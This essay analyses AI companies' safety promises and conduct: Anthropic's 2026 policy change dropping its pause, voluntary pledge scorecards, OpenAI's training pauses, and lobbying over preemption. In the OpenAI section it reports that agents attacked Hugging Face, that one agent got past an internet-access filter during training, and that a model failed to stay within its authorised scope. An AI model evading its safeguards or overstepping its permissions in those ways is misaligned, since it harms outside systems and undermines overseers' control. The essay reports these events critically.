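A company can have several ways out of a single promise. Anthropic promises to delay when it has a lead, but only if it judges its model highly capable and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses when Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant, and the board could delete the promise before it ever took effect.

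### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The company envisaged loosening these restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

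*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes a broader exception from version 2. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own models would then add little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Until another developer created such a risk, Anthropic had to have the required safeguards in place before proceeding with a model that crossed a threshold.

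Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic said that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

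The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. For AI that can automate AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, and test its models' alignment and safeguards. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

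Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promise. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which it will openly grade itself. The company says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had already met two of the goals by launching the security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both were early steps, and an outsider would learn more from whether the projects succeed.

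The other new document is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The new policy mostly requires Anthropic to explain why it is continuing, whereas the old one could require it to stop.

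By July, Anthropic had amended version 3 four times. In April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the guarantee of access to a fully unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

Anthropic also twice revised the threshold at which it considers a model highly capable. One way to cross it is to double the pace of AI progress. Since July, Anthropic has not counted the threshold as crossed if AI is dramatically speeding up research but other factors offset the speedup and overall progress stays constant. The company says it is trying to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it has found hard to define. But its firmest remaining promises to delay depend on this threshold, so revising it also changes those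 promises.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his personal views, he takes significant responsibility for the change and says he had pushed for it for about a year.

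Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked when its goals were difficult but achievable. It led Anthropic to build stronger defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, than it otherwise would have. But people generally understood the next level to require protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much.

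He did not think a pause by Anthropic alone would help, because some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity and the public might see it as a false alarm. He saw a wide "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that its model is safe but can't convince others that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic had introduced stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping to make weapons. Nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

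Karnofsky also worried about the effect on Anthropic's own judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to say that its models had not crossed them. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this kind of incentive could give outsiders a misleading picture of the risk.

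This admission suggests that Anthropic's staff took the promise somewhat seriously. If everyone had expected the company to ignore the policy when it became burdensome, declaring a threshold crossed would have had few consequences and nobody would have felt much pressure. The promise had some force, but it partly pushed people to deny that the trigger had occurred. Observers should therefore be more sceptical of a company's test results when an unfavourable result would oblige it to do something burdensome.

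Karnofsky had a personal stake in Anthropic. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that others were ignoring how much he stood to gain from the company's share sale. His stake is a reason to check his claims about what a pause would achieve, but it doesn't make them wrong. He had also written about exit clauses before he joined Anthropic. METR's original proposal, which he worked on, suggested that a developer might in some scenarios continue despite unacceptable risks if others were racing ahead, provided it openly admitted that its work was no longer safe.

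### What the critics objected to

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause simply because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it. He objected that the company had made the promise and benefited from it. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company the way Ulysses had himself bound to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens.

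Habryka pointed to an old exchange in which someone complained that the first policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. In 2026, Hubinger said he had only meant that the text stated clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka answered that a pause had ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, a condition the policy had not mentioned.

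Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on openness about risk, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm. thezvi credited Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, which he thought better than silently breaking the rule later. But he concluded that the company should now say it is "intending" to do things and stop calling them commitments.

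### Did Anthropic break its promise?

The case that it did can be set out in five steps:

1. Anthropic said that it would pause if its safeguards were not ready.
2. A promise to act in certain circumstances covers the occasions when acting is expensive, since those are the occasions that make a promise necessary.
3. Someone who may cancel a promise whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient has not promised anything.
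4. So if the word "commit" meant anything, Anthropic's right to amend the policy covered improvements to the thresholds and safeguards, but not the removal of the pause.
5. Version 3.0 removed the pause, and therefore broke the promise.

The opposing case has four steps:

1. Anthropic published its right to amend the policy along with the policy.
2. A promise includes the terms on which the speaker offered it.
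3. So Anthropic promised only to follow whichever version was in force, and to change it through the board and in public.
4. It did this, and therefore broke nothing.

A promise that can be cancelled still binds until it is cancelled, so the argument against Anthropic goes too far in claiming that such a promise is no promise. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price "until further notice" owes the lower price to everyone who buys before the notice. Likewise, each version of Anthropic's policy committed the company while that version was in force. Karnofsky adds that revising the policy was long and laborious, so "we can revise anytime" was never an accurate description.

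The defence also has a weakness. If Anthropic promised only to follow the current version of its policy, it could have deleted the pause an hour before it was due and still kept its word. Probably few of the people who welcomed the 2023 policy understood it that way. A company's promise also depends on how its staff explain the text to people who ask, and according to Habryka, some Anthropic staff explained it as binding.

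Neither argument settles the matter, so it helps to ask whether people relied on the promise, whether they had notice of the change, and whether it came just before the promise would have applied.

People relied on the policy to some extent. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, accused Anthropic and its staff of using it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that it had "definitely played some role" in recruitment. He also said that many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgement in presenting the commitments as more ironclad than they were. He rejected the charge about regulation because he believed the policy was meant to make binding rules more likely. Karnofsky suspected there was some truth in the claims of reliance but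 was surprised how few people could say exactly who had promised them what. Someone who took a job because of the policy can't easily undo the years they spent there, so their reliance counts against Anthropic even though a careful reader would have noticed the right to amend the policy.

Anthropic's staff had much more notice than the public. According to Thomas, staff could follow early discussions of something like version 3 from January 2025, and drafts close to the final text circulated widely for at least three months before publication. The public learned of the new policy on the day it took effect. Anthropic could have published a draft in November 2025 and told outsiders that it might drop the pause commitment.

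The timing is less damaging than it might have been, because Anthropic had not declared any model past the thresholds that Karnofsky thought would force a pause. But the company could see those thresholds approaching, and Karnofsky wrote that the last possible moment to revise the policy might come "relatively soon". Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a lower threshold for automating research. This fits the Northmere example, in which a promise becomes less attractive as the chance of having to keep it rises.

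Anthropic made an earlier, much smaller change closer to the time the rule would apply. On 14 May 2025, it amended its policy so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic's reason was that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards and much less from employees stealing the model. The reason may be sound, but an observer can't tell whether the company would have found it persuasive if the stricter standard had been easy to meet.

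On balance, Anthropic kept the promise supported by the text of its commitments but broke the one several of its employees had described. An outsider can reasonably expect the company to follow the current version, but has much less reason to rely on what that version requires of models two years away.

### When "we will if others will" is a commitment

A promise to act only if competitors do the same can be more credible than an unconditional one. Suppose Northmere would lose 5 units by pausing alone, because its rivals would take its customers, but only 1 if they paused too. If breaking a promise would cause it to lose 2 units through damage to its reputation, that is enough to make it keep a promise to pause with its rivals, but not a promise to pause alone.

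This works only if Northmere can tell whether its rivals have really stopped. If it thinks the probability that they have is *q*, pausing has an expected cost of 5 − 4*q*, which is no more than 2 when *q* is at least 75%. Below that level, it will keep training and say that the condition has not been met. "We will pause if our rivals take safety seriously" therefore hardly binds Northmere, because nobody can observe whether the condition has been met. "We will pause within 30 days if these four companies stop training models above a stated size and inspectors confirm it" is a real commitment, because outsiders could show that Northmere had broken it.

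Even clear conditions can leave every developer waiting for the others. If five developers each promise to pause once the other four have done so, they can all keep training forever without breaking their word. To avoid this, they need a common starting date or an agreement that takes effect when the last of them signs.

OpenAI's April 2025 clause works in the opposite direction by letting the company loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

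Outsiders can see that a rival has released a system, although they may know less about its safeguards. Anthropic's version 2 could be triggered earlier and less visibly, by a rival that was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also limited how far it could reduce its safeguards, but the limit depends on the rival's safeguards. If safeguards ran on a scale from 0 to 10 and a careless competitor released a model at 2, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 3 and still be more protective than the competitor. Its promise not to raise the overall risk would have to prevent that drop, and OpenAI itself assesses whether the risk would rise.

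Under version 3, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety and to delay until it can, but only if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise does not apply if even one such competitor is careless or secretive. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition is met. It could instead have promised to delay unless it had evidence that a rival was being careless. Karnofsky opposed promises of that kind because they might force the company into a very costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea. He rated both the benefits and the drawbacks of the existing wording as "pretty low".

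In a blog post on 4 June 2026, "When AI Builds Itself", Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors. It argued that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced models. Anthropic said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and there was a credible way to show that they had slowed down, as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

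These are the right conditions, but Anthropic only recommended that the option to slow down should exist, and did not promise to slow down if they were met. The conditions were also too imprecise to check, because Anthropic did not specify which laboratories had to join, what would count as slowing down or who would verify it. It pointed to arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could count missiles and watch their destruction. Inspecting a data centre would be harder, because inspectors would have to find out whether its chips were training a new model or serving customers.

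Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American he did not think the statement was "a genuine call to slow down". He believed that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. The post appeared days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares. If Giansiracusa is right that a joint pause can't happen, even a company that wanted to race could have endorsed the option while giving up almost nothing, so the endorsement is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions.

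The post contained one modest commitment about Anthropic's own conduct. The company said it would spend the coming months bringing together governments, researchers and rival developers to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work, and would publish the results. Outsiders can check whether it does both. If the talks produced a text that named the laboratories, the limit on training and the inspectors, and Anthropic signed it, outsiders would have a firmer promise to check.

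## Company promises compared with conduct and lobbying

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to search their models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, research the risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House set up no way to monitor these commitments, but researchers have tried to check whether the companies kept them.

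### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept their commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024, and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

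The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of them scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme to deal with insiders. The paper's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because none of the other five companies earned more than two of the three available points, and even if all five had earned two, the average would be under 21%.

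A zero means that outsiders had no evidence of whether a company guarded its model weights, not that it left them unguarded. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private.

High scores can mislead too. Labelling AI-generated sound and images scored highest of all the commitments, at 92%, but half the companies made no models that produce either and passed automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a step towards a commitment even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

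Some points are also much more informative than others. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but any company selling a product would do that, so an observer should learn almost nothing from it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. An observer should learn rather more from this, yet the two points count equally in the total.

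The July 2023 pledges covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose models trailed the leaders could have scored zero on them without breaking a promise. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best, which includes many more models.

The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories did better because their business practices already fitted the commitments. If so, some of the high scores reflect what these companies would have done anyway. Checking this would require knowing what each company was doing in June 2023. The paper recommends that companies report within six months of a pledge on what they have done to carry it out.

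### The Seoul commitments and a safety index

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are easier to check because they had a deadline. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) counted 12 companies that had published one, so eight of the 20 signatories had not.

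A company could also meet the deadline without promising much. In time for the Paris summit, Elon Musk's xAI published a draft that applied only to future models, and the company said it would finish the document within three months. It missed that date and published a final version in August 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first report on the model's safety about three weeks later. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter calling this a breach of the Seoul pledge. Google had described the first release as experimental, and said that it honoured its commitments. The pledge requires public transparency but sets no deadline for a report on each model, so whether Google breached it depends on what readers think transparency is for. If it is meant to help people decide whether to use a model, the report came too late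 for those who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first weeks.

The Seoul text also contains a promise stronger than most company policies. Signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Anthropic signed the text, but its own policy has contained no such general promise since February 2026. The two documents aren't strictly incompatible, since each company chooses its own thresholds, but someone who had read only the Seoul text would expect more of Anthropic than its current policy offers.

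The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes a broader comparison in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, using public documents and an optional company questionnaire. Eight outside experts graded eight companies from A to F. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

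The top companies rank in a similar order in the index and the White House study, but the two measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether companies did what they had said they would do, while the index compares companies with what its graders think a careful company should do. A company that promised little and kept its word would do well in the study and badly in the index. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, including a halt to the development of superintelligence, so readers have reason to look at the evidence behind its grades. Both the study and the index rely heavily on what companies disclose.

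### OpenAI's pauses

Conduct that loses a company money is usually better evidence than what it publishes. OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Announced or reported | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
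| By 25 September | Other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models | Until it was confident that it had additional safeguards |
| 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given |

The August pauses were real, but they covered only reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. OpenAI's announcements did not mention the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. On 3 September, six days after restarting the large run, OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

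The September pause sounds wider. According to the Press Trust of India, it followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference is the ordinary running of a trained model, and tool use means letting it act through other software. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, the pause covered all training of these models. If it applies to all three, training without tools could continue. The press generally reported a pause in training. Either way, the pause did not cover less capable models, and OpenAI was to decide when its safeguards were good enough to end it. OpenAI's safety framework also contains exits that depend on the company's own judgement.

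Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI was still holding it back in mid-November.

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed that any of this work stopped. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published independent reports on the July attack, but these covered what the agents had done. In September Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to place outside evaluators inside the company. Such evaluators could check a future pause if they could see what the computers were running and were free to report it.

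If the pauses happened as described, they are some evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, because they delayed products that earn money and OpenAI could not be sure that its rivals would wait. But a company that cared only about lawsuits and investigations would also have wanted to stop its agents from breaking into other people's systems. Withholding an agent that ignores its instructions is also partly ordinary quality control, since customers don't want one. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI will stop work after an embarrassing failure, but weaker evidence that it would stop because of a worrying test result that nobody else had seen.

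### Anthropic's draft bill

Lobbying is sometimes easier to compare with a company's public statements than its other conduct is. The best-documented example concerns Anthropic and preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter.

Anthropic's public record on state regulation of AI was consistent. In May 2025 it was urging members of Congress to vote against a bill that would stop states from regulating AI, according to two people cited in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). That September it supported California's SB 53. It would have preferred federal rules, but said that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*).

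In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for legislators. It wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework", and that states should keep their full authority if there is no strong federal law. Even with such a law, Anthropic wanted preemption to cover only the particular functions Congress had chosen to take over. An accompanying statement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for preemption to be "surgical".

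On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been confidentially showing to congressional offices. It would have required developers to test their models, publish the results and hire outside evaluators. It would also have displaced state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

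The procedure for blocking a model drew the most criticism. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) also lists automated AI research that makes these risks worse. Commerce would then have to ask a federal court in Washington for an order and explain why nothing less restrictive would work.

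Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

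Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, as well as with Anthropic's own framework.

| | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law | Displaced only by a federal law as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Displaces state rules on frontier AI, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Displaces state rules on frontier AI |
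| Blocking a model | A range of options, from agency orders to lawsuits | Commerce must persuade a court | Commerce can issue emergency orders |
| Outside evaluators | Standards, and possibly licences | They register and certify themselves | They need a licence |

An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That claim is defensible on the question of blocking models, because the framework had listed court-only enforcement among its options and had said that legislators could begin with a lighter approach.

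Anthropic's framework and the leaked draft bill conflict on preemption. The framework made strong federal rules a condition for displacing state law, but the draft would have displaced state law while adopting some of the framework's lightest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, made this argument in a post reproduced by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bores said that by Anthropic's own standards, the bill should have included no preemption at all. Under the draft, for example, states would have lost the power to set rules for evaluators, with no federal standards to replace them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic's framework had warned against the same thing, which it called "evaluator shopping".

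Calvin also argued that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. A state can now ask its own courts for an order. thezvi mentions eight states suing OpenAI for a court order to halt its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. The draft seems designed to stop states from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. However, Exame notes that the draft preserved the federal government's powers under other laws, so Commerce's lawsuit would not have been the only federal remedy.

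### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, responded on 18 October, two days after the leak. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and said the company would rewrite it. Anthropic wanted to make it clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also pointed out that the draft preserved liability under state common law and that some members of Congress would not support any bill without preemption.

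He said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed guarding against abuse, but that the bar could not be "so high that the power never gets used when it’s needed". thezvi replied that the government should be able to take down a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone. Cimino had compared his proposed emergency procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers, but thezvi pointed out that even there the government can get a temporary court order without notice.

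Cimino defended the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion as coming from California law. That law, SB 53, uses the figures to define which risks a developer must plan for and tell the truth about. The draft used them to decide when the government may act, and also required the danger to be imminent. Suppose an evaluator found that Northmere's model M4 gave real help with making a biological weapon, but nobody was known to be planning an attack. SB 53 would require Northmere to assess and manage that risk. Under the draft, a court might well find that the danger was not imminent and leave M4 on sale. Cimino accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

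He also listed ways the draft went further than earlier proposals. A court could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and companies would have to report a model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems. thezvi called the provision on internal use a big improvement. Bullock, who thought the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, liked its provisions on evaluators' access to information.

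Some critics thought the draft was too strong. David Sacks said that its lower threshold for what counts as a frontier system could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Anthropic's framework set the computing threshold at a tenth of SB 53's, but it exempted any company that earned less than $500 million a year from AI and spent less than $1 billion a year on AI research. Very few start-ups are that large, so Sacks's objection is weak if the draft kept this exemption.

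### What the draft reveals about Anthropic

A draft bill may be an opening offer. Cimino said that Anthropic had shared its draft with a few offices for early feedback, and that the draft left out some things the company would like to see. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) also describes it as an early, private draft among several competing proposals.

One problem with this defence is that negotiators usually open by asking for more than they expect to get. If Anthropic mainly wanted strong rules, it should have opened with a strong bill and conceded points later. thezvi read the draft as a sign of what the company would settle for. Anthropic may have thought that Congress would pass nothing stronger, but the FRONTIER Act already had sponsors from both parties.

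Bullock suggested another motive. The draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to make new rules, and a president hostile to one AI company could abuse both. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company could sincerely want AI regulated and still fear this regulator. That would explain the role the draft gave to the courts, but not why evaluators needed no licence or why states should lose their powers.

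While only congressional staff could see the draft, Anthropic could describe it to them in one way and its principles to the public in another. After the draft leaked and the public could read it too, the company promised changes within a weekend. This resembles Farrell and Gibbons' model of mutual discipline, except that here someone other than Anthropic made the message public.

On 30 November Amodei published an essay with five principles for legislation. He asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for a power to stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied. No single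 law could satisfy both these principles and the October draft, because the draft barred states from going further on the subjects it covered.

Amodei called his principles "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An outline has no legal clauses to examine, so the text that Anthropic's lobbyists next give to Congress will be better evidence of the company's position than the essay. If that text still displaces stricter state rules, the essay was the less reliable guide to the company's position.

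In one of the principles, Amodei calls for the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help to build its successor (Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days. A law would delay its competitors too, so the shorter wait is not hypocritical, but it gives a rough idea of how much delay the company will accept on its own.

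### OpenAI and state law

In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. The letter, which OpenAI published, did not name the bill. It asked California to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement with a federal agency, so under the proposal it could have met a state duty through a document it had negotiated voluntarily.

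A company can oppose one bill, or try to soften it, and still support regulation. It may think that the bill is badly drafted, that another government should deal with the matter, or, as Lehane argued in his letter, that fifty sets of rules would be worse than one. Readers can test such an explanation by checking whether the company supports a serious alternative when it has the chance.

OpenAI later did so, at least on paper, when it published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026. Altman met congressional leaders the same week. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of the blueprint for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) explains that OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism", in which federal law would codify recent and pending state laws. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

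Throughout this period OpenAI preferred federal rules to state ones, but it moved from voluntary rules to binding ones. In 2025 it offered a voluntary agreement as a substitute for a state duty, and a year later it asked for a federal duty. In between, SB 53 became law, other states followed, and OpenAI's own agents attacked another company. A developer that must already obey several state laws gives up less by supporting a federal one, particularly if it hopes the federal law will replace them. OpenAI's request in September is therefore weaker evidence of new convictions than the same request would have been in 2025.

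It is more telling that OpenAI endorsed a less demanding version of a Massachusetts safety bill than Anthropic did, as Axios reported.

### Political money

American law requires companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying Congress and which bills they lobbied on, but not whether they supported or opposed those bills. Super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission.

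Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The company also spent at least $90,000 in California over a year to promote policies that favour building data centres. The federal total reveals little about what Anthropic wanted, because it could include both defending state laws and circulating a bill to displace them.

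Election money is easier to interpret because the recipients have known aims. But it matters whose money it is.

| Donor | Whose money | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company's | $20 million in February 2026 | Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards |
| Meta | The company's | $65 million, of which it later withdrew $25 million | Groups that oppose strict AI regulation |
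| Greg and Anna Brockman | Their own | $25 million in 2025 | MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump |

Anthropic announced its donation to Public First Action, a nonprofit that generally doesn't have to name its donors, so the public might otherwise not have learned of it. The gifts from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife appear in federal filings. The couple are also major donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state regulation of AI and chose Bores as its first target.

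OpenAI did not decide on the Brockmans' gifts, and they don't commit it to anything, so their money should not count as the company's. The gifts do show what one of its most powerful executives wants from government and how much he is willing to pay for it. When OpenAI calls for mandatory rules while its president helps to fund a campaign against legislators who write them, observers have grounds to ask which view will prevail inside the company. Anthropic, by contrast, decided as a company to give its $20 million, which supported candidates who might vote for rules stricter than those in Anthropic's draft.

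Trade associations make it harder to tell what a company has lobbied for. Suppose Northmere belongs to an association of 40 technology companies that opposes a bill on safety tests. Northmere may have asked for this, argued against it and lost, or never been consulted. Most members joined for help with taxes or trade, so paying the membership fee is poor evidence of Northmere's view on the bill. Northmere could make its position clear by writing to the legislators itself. If it has publicly called for such tests but doesn't respond to the association's opposition, its silence is some evidence that it isn't committed to them.

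Meta's withdrawal can also be read in more than one way. The reporter Teddy Schleifer, whom thezvi quotes, described it as a cut of about 40% in Meta's planned spending on the midterm elections. thezvi took it as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing ground. Meta may equally have decided that the money was not winning races, or that it would be better spent on lobbying the next Congress.

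## Which statements bind regulators and governments

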